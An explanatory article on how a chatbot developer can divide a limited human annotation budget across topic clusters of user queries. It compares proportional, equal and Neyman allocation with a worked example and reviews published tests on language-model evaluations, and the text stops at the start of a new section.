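# How to divide a human annotation budget across clusters of chatbot queries

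## What is an annotation budget, and which clusters share it?

An annotation budget is the amount of human judgement a company can afford to buy on its chatbot's answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on enormous collections of writing to produce text. Their developers pay people, called annotators, to check whether the answers are good and to help improve them. Each judgement is called an annotation, or label. Users send far more messages than annotators could read, so somebody has to decide which messages to label.

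A practical way to decide is to sort the messages into clusters, or groups of queries on a similar topic or task, and then set how many labels each cluster gets. The developer could spend most of the budget on the most common requests. It could also favour clusters where the model makes mistakes or where a mistake does the most harm, or give rare queries more than their share of the traffic. These rules divide the same budget very differently. Survey statisticians faced an older form of this problem when they had to decide how many households to interview in each district of a country, and much of the theory comes from their work.

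### What annotators do, and what it costs

An annotator may rate an answer on a scale, choose the better of two answers, check the facts in an answer and mark the false ones, or write a correction. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors see two anonymous models' answers to the same question and vote for one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking (Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues, *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, 2025). Written labels take more effort. For *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with LLMs and noted why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. They wrote 10,174 notes, about ten per person.

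Short judgements that need no expertise cost pennies. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, paid crowdworkers $416 to label 5,000 comments, or 8.3 cents each. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) spent about £0.41 per example for labels from three people, or about 14 pence per label. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that an annotator paid A$25 an hour labels 120 lines in that time, which is about 21 Australian cents a line. Expert labels can cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) puts an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour and says some tasks take several hours, so one label can cost over $1,000, more than ten thousand times the price of a hate-speech label.

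None of the cheap examples involves chatbot answers, which take longer to read than a comment or a line of a song. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. The average reply was 1,115 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 800 words of English, which takes three or four minutes to read. At the £9 an hour paid in the TikTok study, reading one reply would cost 45 to 60 pence, not counting any fact-checking.

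Wasted work adds to the bill. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only some of the work, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Carefully recruited local students cost $68.75 per 100, which looked dearer and turned out cheaper. (Per *correct* example the crowdworkers still won, at $59.82 per 100 against $85.13, so even "the price of a label" depends on what one counts.)

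An LLM can label the same TikTok comments for a tenth of a cent each. Developers already use LLMs this way. For example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave LLMs nearly the same guideline as its human annotators and had both compare pairs of answers. But checking that an LLM's labels match what people think still requires human labels. Strong models can also cost much more. The sentiment study estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, close to what the study's crowdworkers cost.

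Any human annotation budget is tiny compared with chatbot traffic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counts 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users above 1 billion by August 2026. At 8.3 cents a label, labeling one day of the 2025 traffic would cost about $218 million. A budget of 10,000 labels covers one in 260,000 of that day's messages. Human annotation also faces obstacles besides cost, since users tell chatbots private things and some of what they write would distress the people paid to read it.

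### Measuring a model and training it

Developers use labels either to measure a model, for example by estimating the fraction of all its answers that are wrong, or to train the next version to be better.

Training on human judgements mostly happens late, after a model has learned to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on queries paired with ideal answers, or train it using scores from a second model, called a reward model. The reward model is itself trained on human preferences, often in the form of comparisons. The same kind of label can be used to rank models or to train them. For example, a vote on Chatbot Arena helps to rank models, while a comparison in *Skywork-Reward-V2* helps to train a reward model. But a single label should not be used to both train and evaluate the same model, because a model's score on questions it has trained on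 is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones.

The best way to divide a budget depends on whether the labels are for measuring the model or training it, because extra labels stop being useful at different points. Suppose a chatbot gets every question about a certain tax form wrong. A developer who only wants to measure the error rate needs perhaps thirty labels there. Thirty wrong answers in a row give about 95% confidence that the true error rate is above 90%, and thirty more would hardly change the estimate. A developer who wants to train the model may want thousands of labels on that form if each correction improves the model, but should get none if the model cannot learn the subject from corrections.

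Suppose the chatbot gets half of the questions about another form wrong, in no visible pattern. Measuring the error rate takes the most labels in this case, because each label is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Even a hundred labels leave a margin of about ten percentage points either way. Whether training labels would help depends on how fast the errors fall as labels are added, which we can't tell from the error rate alone.

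### How messages become clusters

A developer needs clusters before it can divide labels among them, but people can't read a billion messages to create them. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, uses a model to read the messages. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which is also called Clio. In one example from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user wants a caption for a social media video on why small businesses should use video marketing.

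A model reads the conversation and writes a one-sentence summary, "The user wants a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses." Its instructions are to leave out private details. Another program turns the summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places it close to summaries with similar meanings.

An algorithm called k-means then divides the summaries into clusters. It places k centre points on the map and assigns each summary to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its summaries and reassigns the summaries, repeating these two steps until the clusters stop changing. The analyst chooses k, which grows with the amount of data and can reach many thousands.

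A stronger model then reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title for the group. The caption request went into "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". Finally, a model puts similar groups into broader categories, and those into still broader ones. The caption request falls under social media content, which falls under digital marketing. To protect privacy, Clio drops any group with too few users or conversations, so the analyst may lose the rarest topics.

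Tamkin and colleagues remark that conversations form a continuous spread. K-means divides this spread into neighbourhoods. A different value of k would produce different clusters, and no fact determines which set is right.

A run on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81, of which $45 goes on the summaries. The same money would buy fewer than 600 of the hate-speech labels. It is therefore much cheaper for a developer to learn what its users ask about than to learn whether the answers were good.

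To test Clio's sorting, Tamkin and colleagues needed conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad categories, and Claude generated narrower subjects within each, then 19,476 conversations spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped these without help, then assigned each group to the best-fitting of the 20 original categories. It put 94% of conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Because Clio was given the categories, this result shows that it sorts well into known topics, but not that it would have found the same topics unaided. When it worked unaided, the results were mostly sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up in a group that also covered technical troubleshooting.

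On a second set, of 19,488 synthetic conversations about harmful subjects such as drug manufacture and dangerous home medical procedures, accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which also made the test conversations worse. A developer who wants extra labels on dangerous topics should therefore expect the borders of those clusters to be less reliable.

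Small clusters are also fragile because even a low sorting error rate can fill them mostly with unrelated messages. Suppose a topic makes up one message in 2,000, and the sorter wrongly adds one in every thousand of the other messages to its cluster. The cluster then holds about two unrelated messages for every one that belongs, so about two thirds of its labels go to unrelated messages.

### How concentrated is real use?

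OpenAI instead fixes the categories in advance. Chatterji and colleagues had an LLM assign messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations to 24 categories, which they grouped into seven topics. Three of these topics made up about 77% of use: practical guidance (including tutoring and how-to advice), seeking information, and writing.

The newest figures are somewhat lower, totaling just under 70%. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), OpenAI's monthly data for September 2026 put practical guidance at 28.1% of messages, writing at 21.4% and seeking information at 20.2%. The seven-point difference from the paper may not be a real fall, because the two series differ even for the same months. For mid-2025, the paper puts seeking information at 24% and the monthly data put it at 18.3%, although both use the same classifier instructions. OpenAI has not explained the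 gap. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the page that carries the monthly series, the data also leave out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, and so probably understate business and technical use.

Bhandarkar and colleagues found a similar-looking number among a very different set of users. They analysed conversations from Chatbot Arena and a related demo site, gathered between April and August 2023, using BERTopic, which, like Clio, embeds texts and groups similar ones. It found 29 topics, and the ten largest covered 78.3% of the classified prompts. The true concentration was lower, because the researchers left out some 24,000 prompts that fitted no topic, along with everything not in English. Those unclassified prompts are the odd and rare queries that a labelling plan most easily overlooks.

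Use of Claude looks scattered or concentrated depending on whether one counts tasks or occupations. Anthropic's Economic Index (2026) matched a million conversations from February 2026 to O\*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. The ten most common tasks accounted for 19% of conversations, down from 24% three months before, but tasks from computing and mathematical occupations together made up 35%.

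The cleanest evidence on this point comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has the same title as the OpenAI paper. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and sorted them in two ways. With OpenAI's categories, about 72% of the conversations fell into the three big topics. An algorithm then sorted each country's conversations into 36 to 53 groups, the largest of which held only about 7% to 9% of conversations. The users were online gig workers, who are hardly typical of their countries, but that does not affect the comparison because both methods sorted the same conversations.

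Health questions show why the choice of clusters matters to a labelling plan. OpenAI's seven topics put health under practical guidance, together with homework help and creative ideas. In the second sorting, health and wellness was the largest cluster in India (8.0%) and in Brazil (9.2%). A developer who divided labels among the seven topics could assign many to practical guidance without noticing how few went to medical answers. OpenAI does not always use the same scheme. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses a classifier with 53 categories.

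Shares also depend on the product. When Yan and colleagues used the same categories for five chatbots, seeking information made up 34.2% of requests on ChatGPT but 63.3% on Perplexity, which is built around web search. The exact values are unreliable because people choose which conversations to share in public and the classifier agreed with human judges only 82% of the time, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A company should therefore take its traffic shares from its own logs.

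### Notation and a running example

A few symbols make it possible to compare the rules exactly. The letter k stands for any one cluster.

- The traffic share wₖ is the fraction of all user messages that fall in cluster k. The shares add up to 1.
- The error rate eₖ is the fraction of the model's answers in the cluster that a competent annotator would judge wrong or unacceptable.
- The harm weight hₖ is how bad an average failure in the cluster is, on a scale where a harmless failure counts as 1.
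- The allocation nₖ is the number of labels the cluster receives. The allocations add up to the budget, n.

The example below uses invented round numbers, chosen so that the rules give clearly different results. The budget is n = 10,000 labels.

| Cluster | Traffic share wₖ | Error rate eₖ | Harm weight hₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Writing help | 0.50 | 2% | 1 |
| B. Common facts | 0.30 | 4% | 1 |
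| C. Obscure facts | 0.12 | 30% | 2 |
| D. Health and medication | 0.0795 | 10% | 20 |
| E. Suicide and self-harm | 0.0005 | 10% | 1,000 |

Out of a million messages, then, 500,000 ask for help with writing and 500 concern suicide or self-harm, a share close to OpenAI's published estimate for messages that show signs of suicidal thinking. A harm weight of 20 means that one average failure on a health question counts as much as twenty clumsy emails. Multiplying each traffic share by its error rate and adding up the results gives the model's overall error rate:

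Σ wₖeₖ = 0.010 + 0.012 + 0.036 + 0.00795 + 0.00005 = 0.066

So the model fails on 66,000 of the million messages, or 6.6%. More than half of those failures, 36,000, come from obscure facts, and only 50 come from cluster E.

In this example, a coarser taxonomy would hide where most of the errors are. If B and C are merged into one cluster called "facts", it has a traffic share of 0.42 and an error rate of 11.4% (0.048 divided by 0.42). The model hasn't changed, but a developer would see a moderate problem spread over 42% of traffic, when most of it lies in a part less than a third that size. Merging clusters also affects some rules for dividing labels more than others. If every cluster gets the same number of labels, merging B and C cuts their combined share of the budget from two fifths to a quarter. If labels are divided in proportion to traffic, B and C get 42% of the budget whether or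 not they are merged.

The example makes the problem look easier than it is in two ways. First, it assumes that all labels cost the same. In practice, D and E call for clinicians or trained counsellors, so a fixed sum of money would buy fewer labels there than in A. Second, the table treats all three columns as known. A system like Clio supplies the traffic shares for a few dollars, but a developer can only learn the error rates by collecting labels, often from the same budget it is trying to divide. Someone also has to decide whether a failure in cluster E is a thousand or ten thousand times as bad as a clumsy email, because labelling can't settle that.

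## When is labelling in proportion to traffic the best way to measure quality?

Proportional allocation gives each cluster labels according to its share of traffic. In the running example, writing help gets 5,000 of the 10,000 labels, and suicide and self-harm gets 5. For estimating the fraction of all a chatbot's answers that are wrong, no other division is more precise if the answers are about equally unpredictable in every cluster. A developer who has no idea how unpredictable they are can hardly do better. If the clusters differ and the developer knows how, a rule called Neyman allocation reaches the same precision with fewer labels, about a fifth fewer in the example. Researchers who tried such rules on language models in 2026 mostly saved a smaller share of labels than that, and when they guessed wrong about the clusters, they sometimes did much worse than with proportional allocation.

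### The plain average

With proportional allocation, the developer counts the wrong answers and divides by 10,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated samples would be the true error rate, 6.6% in the example. The developer doesn't have to guess error rates or harm weights first. Because the labelled messages resemble the traffic, the developer can also use the same sample to estimate things they hadn't planned to measure, such as how often the chatbot refuses a request.

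Other divisions lose this convenience. If each of the five clusters gets 2,000 labels, the plain average comes out at 11.2%, because obscure facts now make up a fifth of the labels but only 12% of the traffic. The remedy is to work out the error rate in each cluster separately and weight it by traffic share:

estimate = Σ wₖêₖ

Here êₖ is the fraction of wrong answers among the labels in cluster k. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a weighted average like this is unbiased for any set of clusters and any division of labels, as long as each cluster gets at least one label and the developer picks messages at random within it. This is because a random sample from a cluster has, on average, that cluster's error rate, and the weighted sum of those rates is the overall rate. So the rules in this section differ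 only in precision, meaning how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next.

The 6.6% reflects what users experience because it is the chance that a randomly chosen message gets a bad answer. It gives a bad answer about suicide the same weight as a clumsy email, so a developer who cares about the difference needs an estimate that weights bad answers by harm.

### Messages, conversations or users?

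Traffic can be counted in messages, conversations or users, and the choice can change a cluster's share. Suppose one programmer sends the chatbot 60 messages in a single conversation, while 20 people each ask one question about a medicine. Programming then makes up 75% of the messages but only about 5% of the conversations and of the users. Counting messages suits a developer who wants to know how often an answer is bad, while counting users is better for learning what the typical person experiences.

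Message counts and conversation counts are easy to mix up. Chatterji and colleagues classified messages, but their abstract gives the three biggest topics' share "of all conversations". The two units are not interchangeable, since the study covered 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

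A few heavy users can also dominate a message count. OpenAI dealt with this when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on requests customers had typed into its test page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, kept at most 200 prompts per user and removed prompts that shared a long opening with another. Otherwise, one person who ran the same template thousands of times could have crowded out hundreds of others. The shares they published (45.6% of prompts asked the model to generate text, 12.4% were open questions) therefore describe the trimmed data, not the raw traffic. A developer can use the same cap when measuring quality, but the average then gives the heaviest users less weight than their share of traffic, though still more than light users.

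Several labels from one conversation also provide less information than the same number from separate conversations. If the chatbot misunderstands the first message, its next nine answers may all be wrong for the same reason. The formulas below assume that the developer picks messages independently, so they overstate an estimate's precision if many labels come from the same few conversations.

### What clusters add to a random sample

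A developer could get roughly proportional labels without clusters by simple random sampling, which here means picking 10,000 messages at random from all traffic. About 1,200 would concern obscure facts, but the number could easily be 1,150 or 1,250, and a sample with too many of these error-prone questions makes the estimated error rate too high. Stratified sampling removes this variation by dividing the traffic into groups, called strata (here, the clusters), and drawing a random sample of fixed size from each.

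Chance affects the sample most in small clusters. A random sample of 2,000 messages contains, on average, one from cluster E (suicide and self-harm), but there is a 37% chance that it contains none (0.9995 to the power 2,000). Stratifying guarantees one, although a single label is of little use.

The gain in precision depends on how much the labels vary within a cluster. The usual measure is the standard deviation, σₖ. For right-or-wrong labels, σₖ² = eₖ(1 − eₖ), so σₖ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the model is wrong half the time and falls towards zero when it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The variance of the weighted average, which is the square of its typical error, is

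V = Σ wₖ²σₖ² / nₖ

The variance formula leaves out a correction that matters only when the sample includes a sizeable part of a cluster. With proportional allocation, nₖ = n·wₖ, and the formula simplifies to Σ wₖσₖ² / n. Simple random sampling has variance e(1 − e) / n, where e is the overall error rate. This exceeds the variance under proportional allocation by Σ wₖ(eₖ − e)² / n, which measures how far the clusters' error rates are from the overall rate.

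In the example, the variance times n is 0.0616 for simple random sampling and 0.0537 for proportional allocation, so proportional allocation needs about 13% fewer labels for the same precision. Most of the saving comes from cluster C, obscure facts, whose error rate of 30% is far from the average. If all the clusters had the same error rate, stratifying would save nothing, even if they looked like sensible topics.

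### Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation still spends half the budget on writing help, where 98 answers in 100 are fine and another label seldom changes the estimate. One more label in cluster k lowers the variance by wₖ²σₖ² / (nₖ(nₖ + 1)), as Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, work out. If this gain is larger in one cluster than in another, moving a label there improves the estimate. At the best division no such move helps, so the gains must be equal. For large samples this means that wₖσₖ / nₖ is the same in every cluster, which gives

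nₖ = n · wₖσₖ / Σ wⱼσⱼ

A rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 gives each cluster labels in proportion to its traffic share times its standard deviation, and the variance falls to (Σ wₖσₖ)² / n. To get whole numbers, one can start with one label per cluster and hand out the rest one at a time, each to the cluster with the largest gain. Morikawa and colleagues point out that this is the same procedure as the Huntington–Hill method, which the United States uses to divide House seats among the states.

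| Cluster | σₖ | Equal | Proportional | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Writing help | 0.140 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 3,369 |
| B. Common facts | 0.196 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,829 |
| C. Obscure facts | 0.458 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 2,647 |
| D. Health and medication | 0.300 | 2,000 | 795 | 1,148 |
| E. Suicide and self-harm | 0.300 | 2,000 | 5 | 7 |
| Variance × n | | 0.0597 | 0.0537 | 0.0432 |

Neyman allocation more than doubles the labels for obscure facts and takes most of them from writing help. Its variance is 20% below that of proportional allocation, so about 8,040 labels would give the same precision as 10,000 allocated proportionally. The margin of error shrinks by less. The 95% margin around the 6.6% error rate is 0.49 percentage points for simple random sampling, 0.45 for proportional allocation and 0.41 for Neyman. Cluster E gains two labels. Even if the model got half of that cluster's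 questions wrong, it would get only about 12 labels, because its traffic share is so small. Neyman allocation therefore doesn't ensure adequate coverage of rare or dangerous topics.

When every cluster has the same standard deviation, σₖ cancels out of the formula, leaving proportional allocation. In general, the variance under proportional allocation exceeds the variance under Neyman allocation by Σ wₖ(σₖ − σ̄)² / n, where σ̄ is the traffic-weighted average of the standard deviations. For right-or-wrong labels, the difference is often tiny. If every cluster has an error rate between 20% and 80%, all the standard deviations lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and proportional allocation needs at most 1.3% more labels than Neyman allocation for the same precision. For error rates between 10% and 90%, it needs at most 7% more. The difference becomes serious only when the model is almost always right in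 some clusters and not in others. This is probably often true of good chatbots, and it is true of the one in the example.

The developer doesn't need exact standard deviations. Averaging the proportional and Neyman columns above gives a variance times n of 0.0452, which achieves 81% of the possible gain. This compromise also does less damage than full Neyman allocation if the estimates favour the wrong clusters.

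Proportional allocation can also make sense when the clusters' error rates are unknown. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) consider a guarantee that holds whatever the error rates are. It is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to fall far from its true value. The guarantee gets tighter as Σ wₖ² / nₖ gets smaller, where wₖ is cluster k's share of traffic and nₖ is the number of labels it receives. For a fixed number of labels, proportional allocation minimizes that sum.

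### When labels differ in price

If a label in cluster k costs cₖ, the developer should compare the gain per dollar instead of the gain per label. The same argument gives nₖ proportional to wₖσₖ / √cₖ.

Suppose that labels in D and E need clinicians and cost nine times as much as the others, and that the budget would buy 10,000 ordinary labels. The best division is about 2,737 labels for A, 2,298 for B, 2,150 for C, 311 for D and 2 for E. Health (D) gets far fewer labels than the 1,148 it had when all labels cost the same, but its share of the money rises from 11% to 28%. This is because the best number of labels falls with the square root of their price, so a ninefold price cuts the number to roughly a third or a quarter rather than a ninth. Proportional allocation would buy only about 6,100 labels with this budget, and its variance would be about a third higher than that of the best division.

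### Comparing clusters with one another

Sometimes the developer wants to know whether the chatbot is worse on one subject than on another. Traffic shares then don't affect the best split of labels. The variance of the difference between two clusters' estimated error rates is σⱼ² / nⱼ + σₖ² / nₖ. For a fixed total number of labels, splitting them in proportion to the clusters' standard deviations minimizes this variance.

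Standard deviations usually differ much less between clusters than traffic does. In the example, the largest standard deviation is about three times the smallest, while the largest traffic share is a thousand times the smallest. A developer who cares equally about all ten pairs of clusters should give about 1,000 labels to A, 1,400 to B, 3,300 to C and 2,150 each to D and E. If the error rates are unknown, equal samples from each cluster are a good approximation.

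Proportional allocation can make such comparisons too imprecise to be useful. Cluster D gets 795 labels and cluster E gets 5, so the margin of error on the difference between them is about 26 percentage points. With 2,000 labels each, the margin is under 2 points. Equal samples give the estimate of the overall error rate only 11% more variance than proportional allocation does, because queries about obscure facts happen to gain labels too. With other sets of strata, equal samples can increase the variance much more, as in the first of the tests below.

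### Tests on language models

Researchers usually test these rules on a dataset in which every answer already has a label. They hide the labels and use each rule to choose a few to reveal. Repeating this thousands of times gives the rule's mean squared error, the average squared distance between its estimate and the true value. Under random sampling, this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a rule that lowers it by 10% saves about 10% of the labelling budget. Most of the tests use exam questions, not chatbot traffic, and group them by some measure of confidence instead of by topic.

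Choi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to answer 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and to state how confident it was in each answer. They grouped the answers into strata by confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points for equal allocation and 2.46 for proportional. Neyman allocation reached 2.41, but it used the true standard deviations, which no developer would have in practice. A simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so equal allocation did worse than not stratifying. GPT-5.5 was confident in most of its answers, and equal allocation put most of the labels on the few less confident ones.

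Liu, Liu and colleagues tried to approximate Neyman allocation without any human labels. They had a small model answer each question ten times. They put the questions on which all ten answers agreed into one stratum and split the rest into four equal-sized strata by how much the answers disagreed. They used this disagreement as a rough guide to how much the larger model's results would vary. They compared five rules on MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, averaging over budgets from 50 to 800 labels.

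| Rule | Labels in proportion to | Mean squared error (simple random sampling = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | stratum size | 91.4 |
| Equal | (same for all) | 90.9 |
| Power | square root of stratum size | 86.3 |
| Approximate Neyman | size × estimated spread | 83.7 |
| True Neyman | size × actual standard deviation | 82.8 |

The smallest differences in the table are noise. At 100 labels, the approximate Neyman rule beat the true one, 80.7 to 85.7, which can only be chance. But the gap of nearly eight points between proportional and approximate Neyman allocation is probably real. On four benchmarks, including one with images, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than simple random sampling. Compared with proportional allocation, which is the fairer comparison, it needed about 8% fewer labels on MMLU-Redux.

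The rule that did so well departed only modestly from proportional allocation. Before allocating labels, the researchers added 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation, although a true one can't exceed 0.5. As a result, no stratum could be sampled at more than five thirds the rate of any other. Adding anything from 0.5 to 1 worked about equally well, but adding 5, which makes the allocation almost proportional, was worse.

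In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a less cautious rule using existing human judgements of 19 question-answering systems. Each system had given 1,000 answers with a cited document, and people had judged whether the document supported each answer. An automatic scorer had also estimated the probability that each answer was supported. The team sorted each system's answers into ten strata by score, then divided 250 labels among the strata either in proportion to size or by a Neyman rule that treated the scorer's probabilities as accurate.

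The Neyman rule lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, and raised it for the other six. In the worst case, the error rose by 71.7%. The scorer had given every answer in the top stratum a probability close to 1 of being supported, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, but people had rejected 23% of those answers. Making the scorer's probabilities more extreme worsened results in 26 of 27 cases, while making them less extreme improved results in 20.

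The same study includes the evidence closest to real chatbot traffic, three datasets (one from Chatbot Arena) in which people chose between two answers to the same request. The Neyman rule made little difference here, changing the mean squared error by between −7% and +4% compared with proportional allocation. People's preferences between two decent answers may be about equally hard to predict in every stratum, which would make proportional allocation close to the best. Sorting answers into ten strata by score helped much more. Without these strata, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on these datasets, and almost three times as high for one of the question-answering systems.

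Measuring each system more accurately didn't always help in picking the best one. With 250 labels per system, proportional allocation correctly identified the best of the 19 systems in 99.07% of replays, compared with 97.21% for the Neyman rule, even though the Neyman rule gave most systems a more accurate score.

*Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Saldías, Foster and colleagues, 2022) used automatic quality scores to predict how much human ratings would vary within each document. For Chinese-to-English translation, the average error was 0.250 with proportional allocation, 0.290 with random sampling and 0.356 with the supposedly optimal allocation. The order was the same for English to German. The supposedly optimal method concentrates labels where ratings are predicted to vary more, so poor predictions make it much less accurate, and here the automatic scores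 agreed only loosely with the human ratings.

### Learning the standard deviations from a pilot

The developer can instead spend part of the budget on finding out. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, sets out the two-step version: take a small first sample of the same size from every stratum, estimate each standard deviation, and divide the rest of the budget by Neyman's formula. (There the strata are single questions and the budget is a number of calls to the model, but the arithmetic is the same.)

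The formula can misallocate labels when a pilot happens to contain no errors. If the developer labels 100 answers in cluster A, where the error rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that all of them are correct. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns no further labels to cluster A, which makes up half of the chatbot's traffic.

Morikawa and colleagues measured this damage by simulating five strata that held 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% of the items, with error rates rising from 2% in the largest to 35% in the smallest, much like the example here. With budgets of 100 to 2,000 labels, equal allocation had 1.36 to 1.49 times the mean squared error of true Neyman allocation. The two-step method had 3.8 to 38 times the error of Neyman allocation, and a version that updated its estimates after every label and always chose the stratum with the largest estimated gain had up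 to 79 times.

The paper's own method, TS-Neyman, differs from that last version only in that it draws a random value for each variance from the range that is plausible given the labels so far, rather than using the current estimate. It uses these values to compute the gain from one more label in each stratum, then labels an item from the stratum with the largest gain. A stratum with few labels has a wide range of plausible values, so it can still be chosen even if its first labels were all the same. In the simulation, the mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the error under true Neyman allocation.

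Morikawa and colleagues then compared the methods on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, by estimating how often a program had misclassified them. This is content moderation rather than chatbot traffic, but the comparison is useful because each of the five strata held about a fifth of the data, which made equal allocation almost the same as proportional. The estimates from equal allocation had 1% to 21% more error than those from true Neyman allocation, even though the program misclassified 2.1% of comments in its most confident fifth and 31.2% in its least confident. A perfect rule could therefore have saved at most about a sixth of the labels. TS-Neyman stayed within 8% of true Neyman allocation, while the two-step method had up to 16 times the error. TS-Neyman also needs each label before it can choose the next item, which is awkward for a company that sends out work in batches.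 Morikawa and colleagues advise a minimum number of labels for every stratum in any case, since a rule designed for the overall average can leave too few labels for small groups that matter for safety or fairness.

Reusing a pilot's labels in the final estimate makes the estimated error rate too low on average. A cluster whose pilot contains unusually few errors looks predictable and gets few further labels, so its estimate stays too low. A cluster with unusually many errors gets more labels, which correct its estimate. Liu, Zou and colleagues found biases of up to 1.83 percentage points from this reuse. On the 19 question-answering systems, allocating labels by the pilot alone never beat allocating them by automatic scores alone, but averaging the two allocations did so for 17. Even then, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time.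 On the preference data, averaging helped in only one of eight cases. The researchers recommend that a team with no relevant past labels skip the pilot, group the answers into strata by automatic score, and sample each stratum in proportion to its size.

### Adding an LLM's judgements

An LLM can judge far more answers than people can, and a technique called prediction-powered inference combines its judgments with human labels. Suppose an LLM judge approves 95% of a million health answers. People check 200 of them and approve 89%, while the judge approved 94% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate is about 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 90%. The human labels only measure the judge's mistakes, so fewer are needed if those mistakes don't vary much from answer to answer.

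*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) makes the correction separately in each stratum and weights the results by stratum size. This helps when the judge is too generous on some kinds of answer and too harsh on others. Neyman's formula still applies, but σₖ now measures how much the gap between the human label and the judge's score varies. More human labels should therefore go where the judge's error varies most, even if the chatbot's answers there are mostly good. In a test on summaries of documents in several languages, 300 human ratings gave about as narrow a margin of error as 600 would have given without the judge or the strata.

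Much of that gain may come from the strata rather than the correction. After Liu, Zou and colleagues sorted answers into ten strata by the judge's score, the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%.

Varying the rate of human review between strata also has modest effects. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates the savings for two strata using R², the fraction of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If R² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, unequal rates save up to 12.9% of the human reviews. If it is 0.6 and 0.3, they save barely 2%. In one worked example, the strata have 500 answers each and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the goal is to match the precision of 200 human ratings. The plan with the fewest human reviews uses 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second, for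 a total of 94. Using the same rate in both strata would take about 101 by the same formula. These figures are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and they assume that the developer already knows each R², which requires human labels.

How many answers should people check at all? Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the answer from the two prices and the judge's accuracy. If people check a random fraction p of the answers, the best value is

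p = √( (c_judge / c_human) · M / (S − M) )

where S is the variance of the human ratings and M is the average squared gap between the judge's ratings and theirs. If a human label costs 100 times as much as the judge's and M is a fifth of S, people should check one answer in twenty. If M is nearly as large as S, the judge is useless and people should rate everything. When some answers are harder to judge than others, the chance of a human check should rise with the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to the point where people check every such answer.

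A judge that agrees with people most of the time can still fail this test. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, and used the exam's answer key to work out how often each judge approved right and wrong answers. From these rates they calculated how many human labels each judge would save if there were no key. They corrected for the judges' mistakes with a different method from prediction-powered inference, but for the same purpose. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but a judge that approved everything would have scored about 81%, because GPT-5.5 answered about that share of the questions correctly. Correcting for Claude's mistakes would have taken four times as many human labels as having people check a random sample directly. Only 6 of the 56 pairs of models would have saved any human labels. After the cost of running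 the judge, the best of these six would save money if a human label cost more than about 9 cents, and the worst only if it cost more than $21.55.

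## How soon do frequent query types stop repaying more labels?

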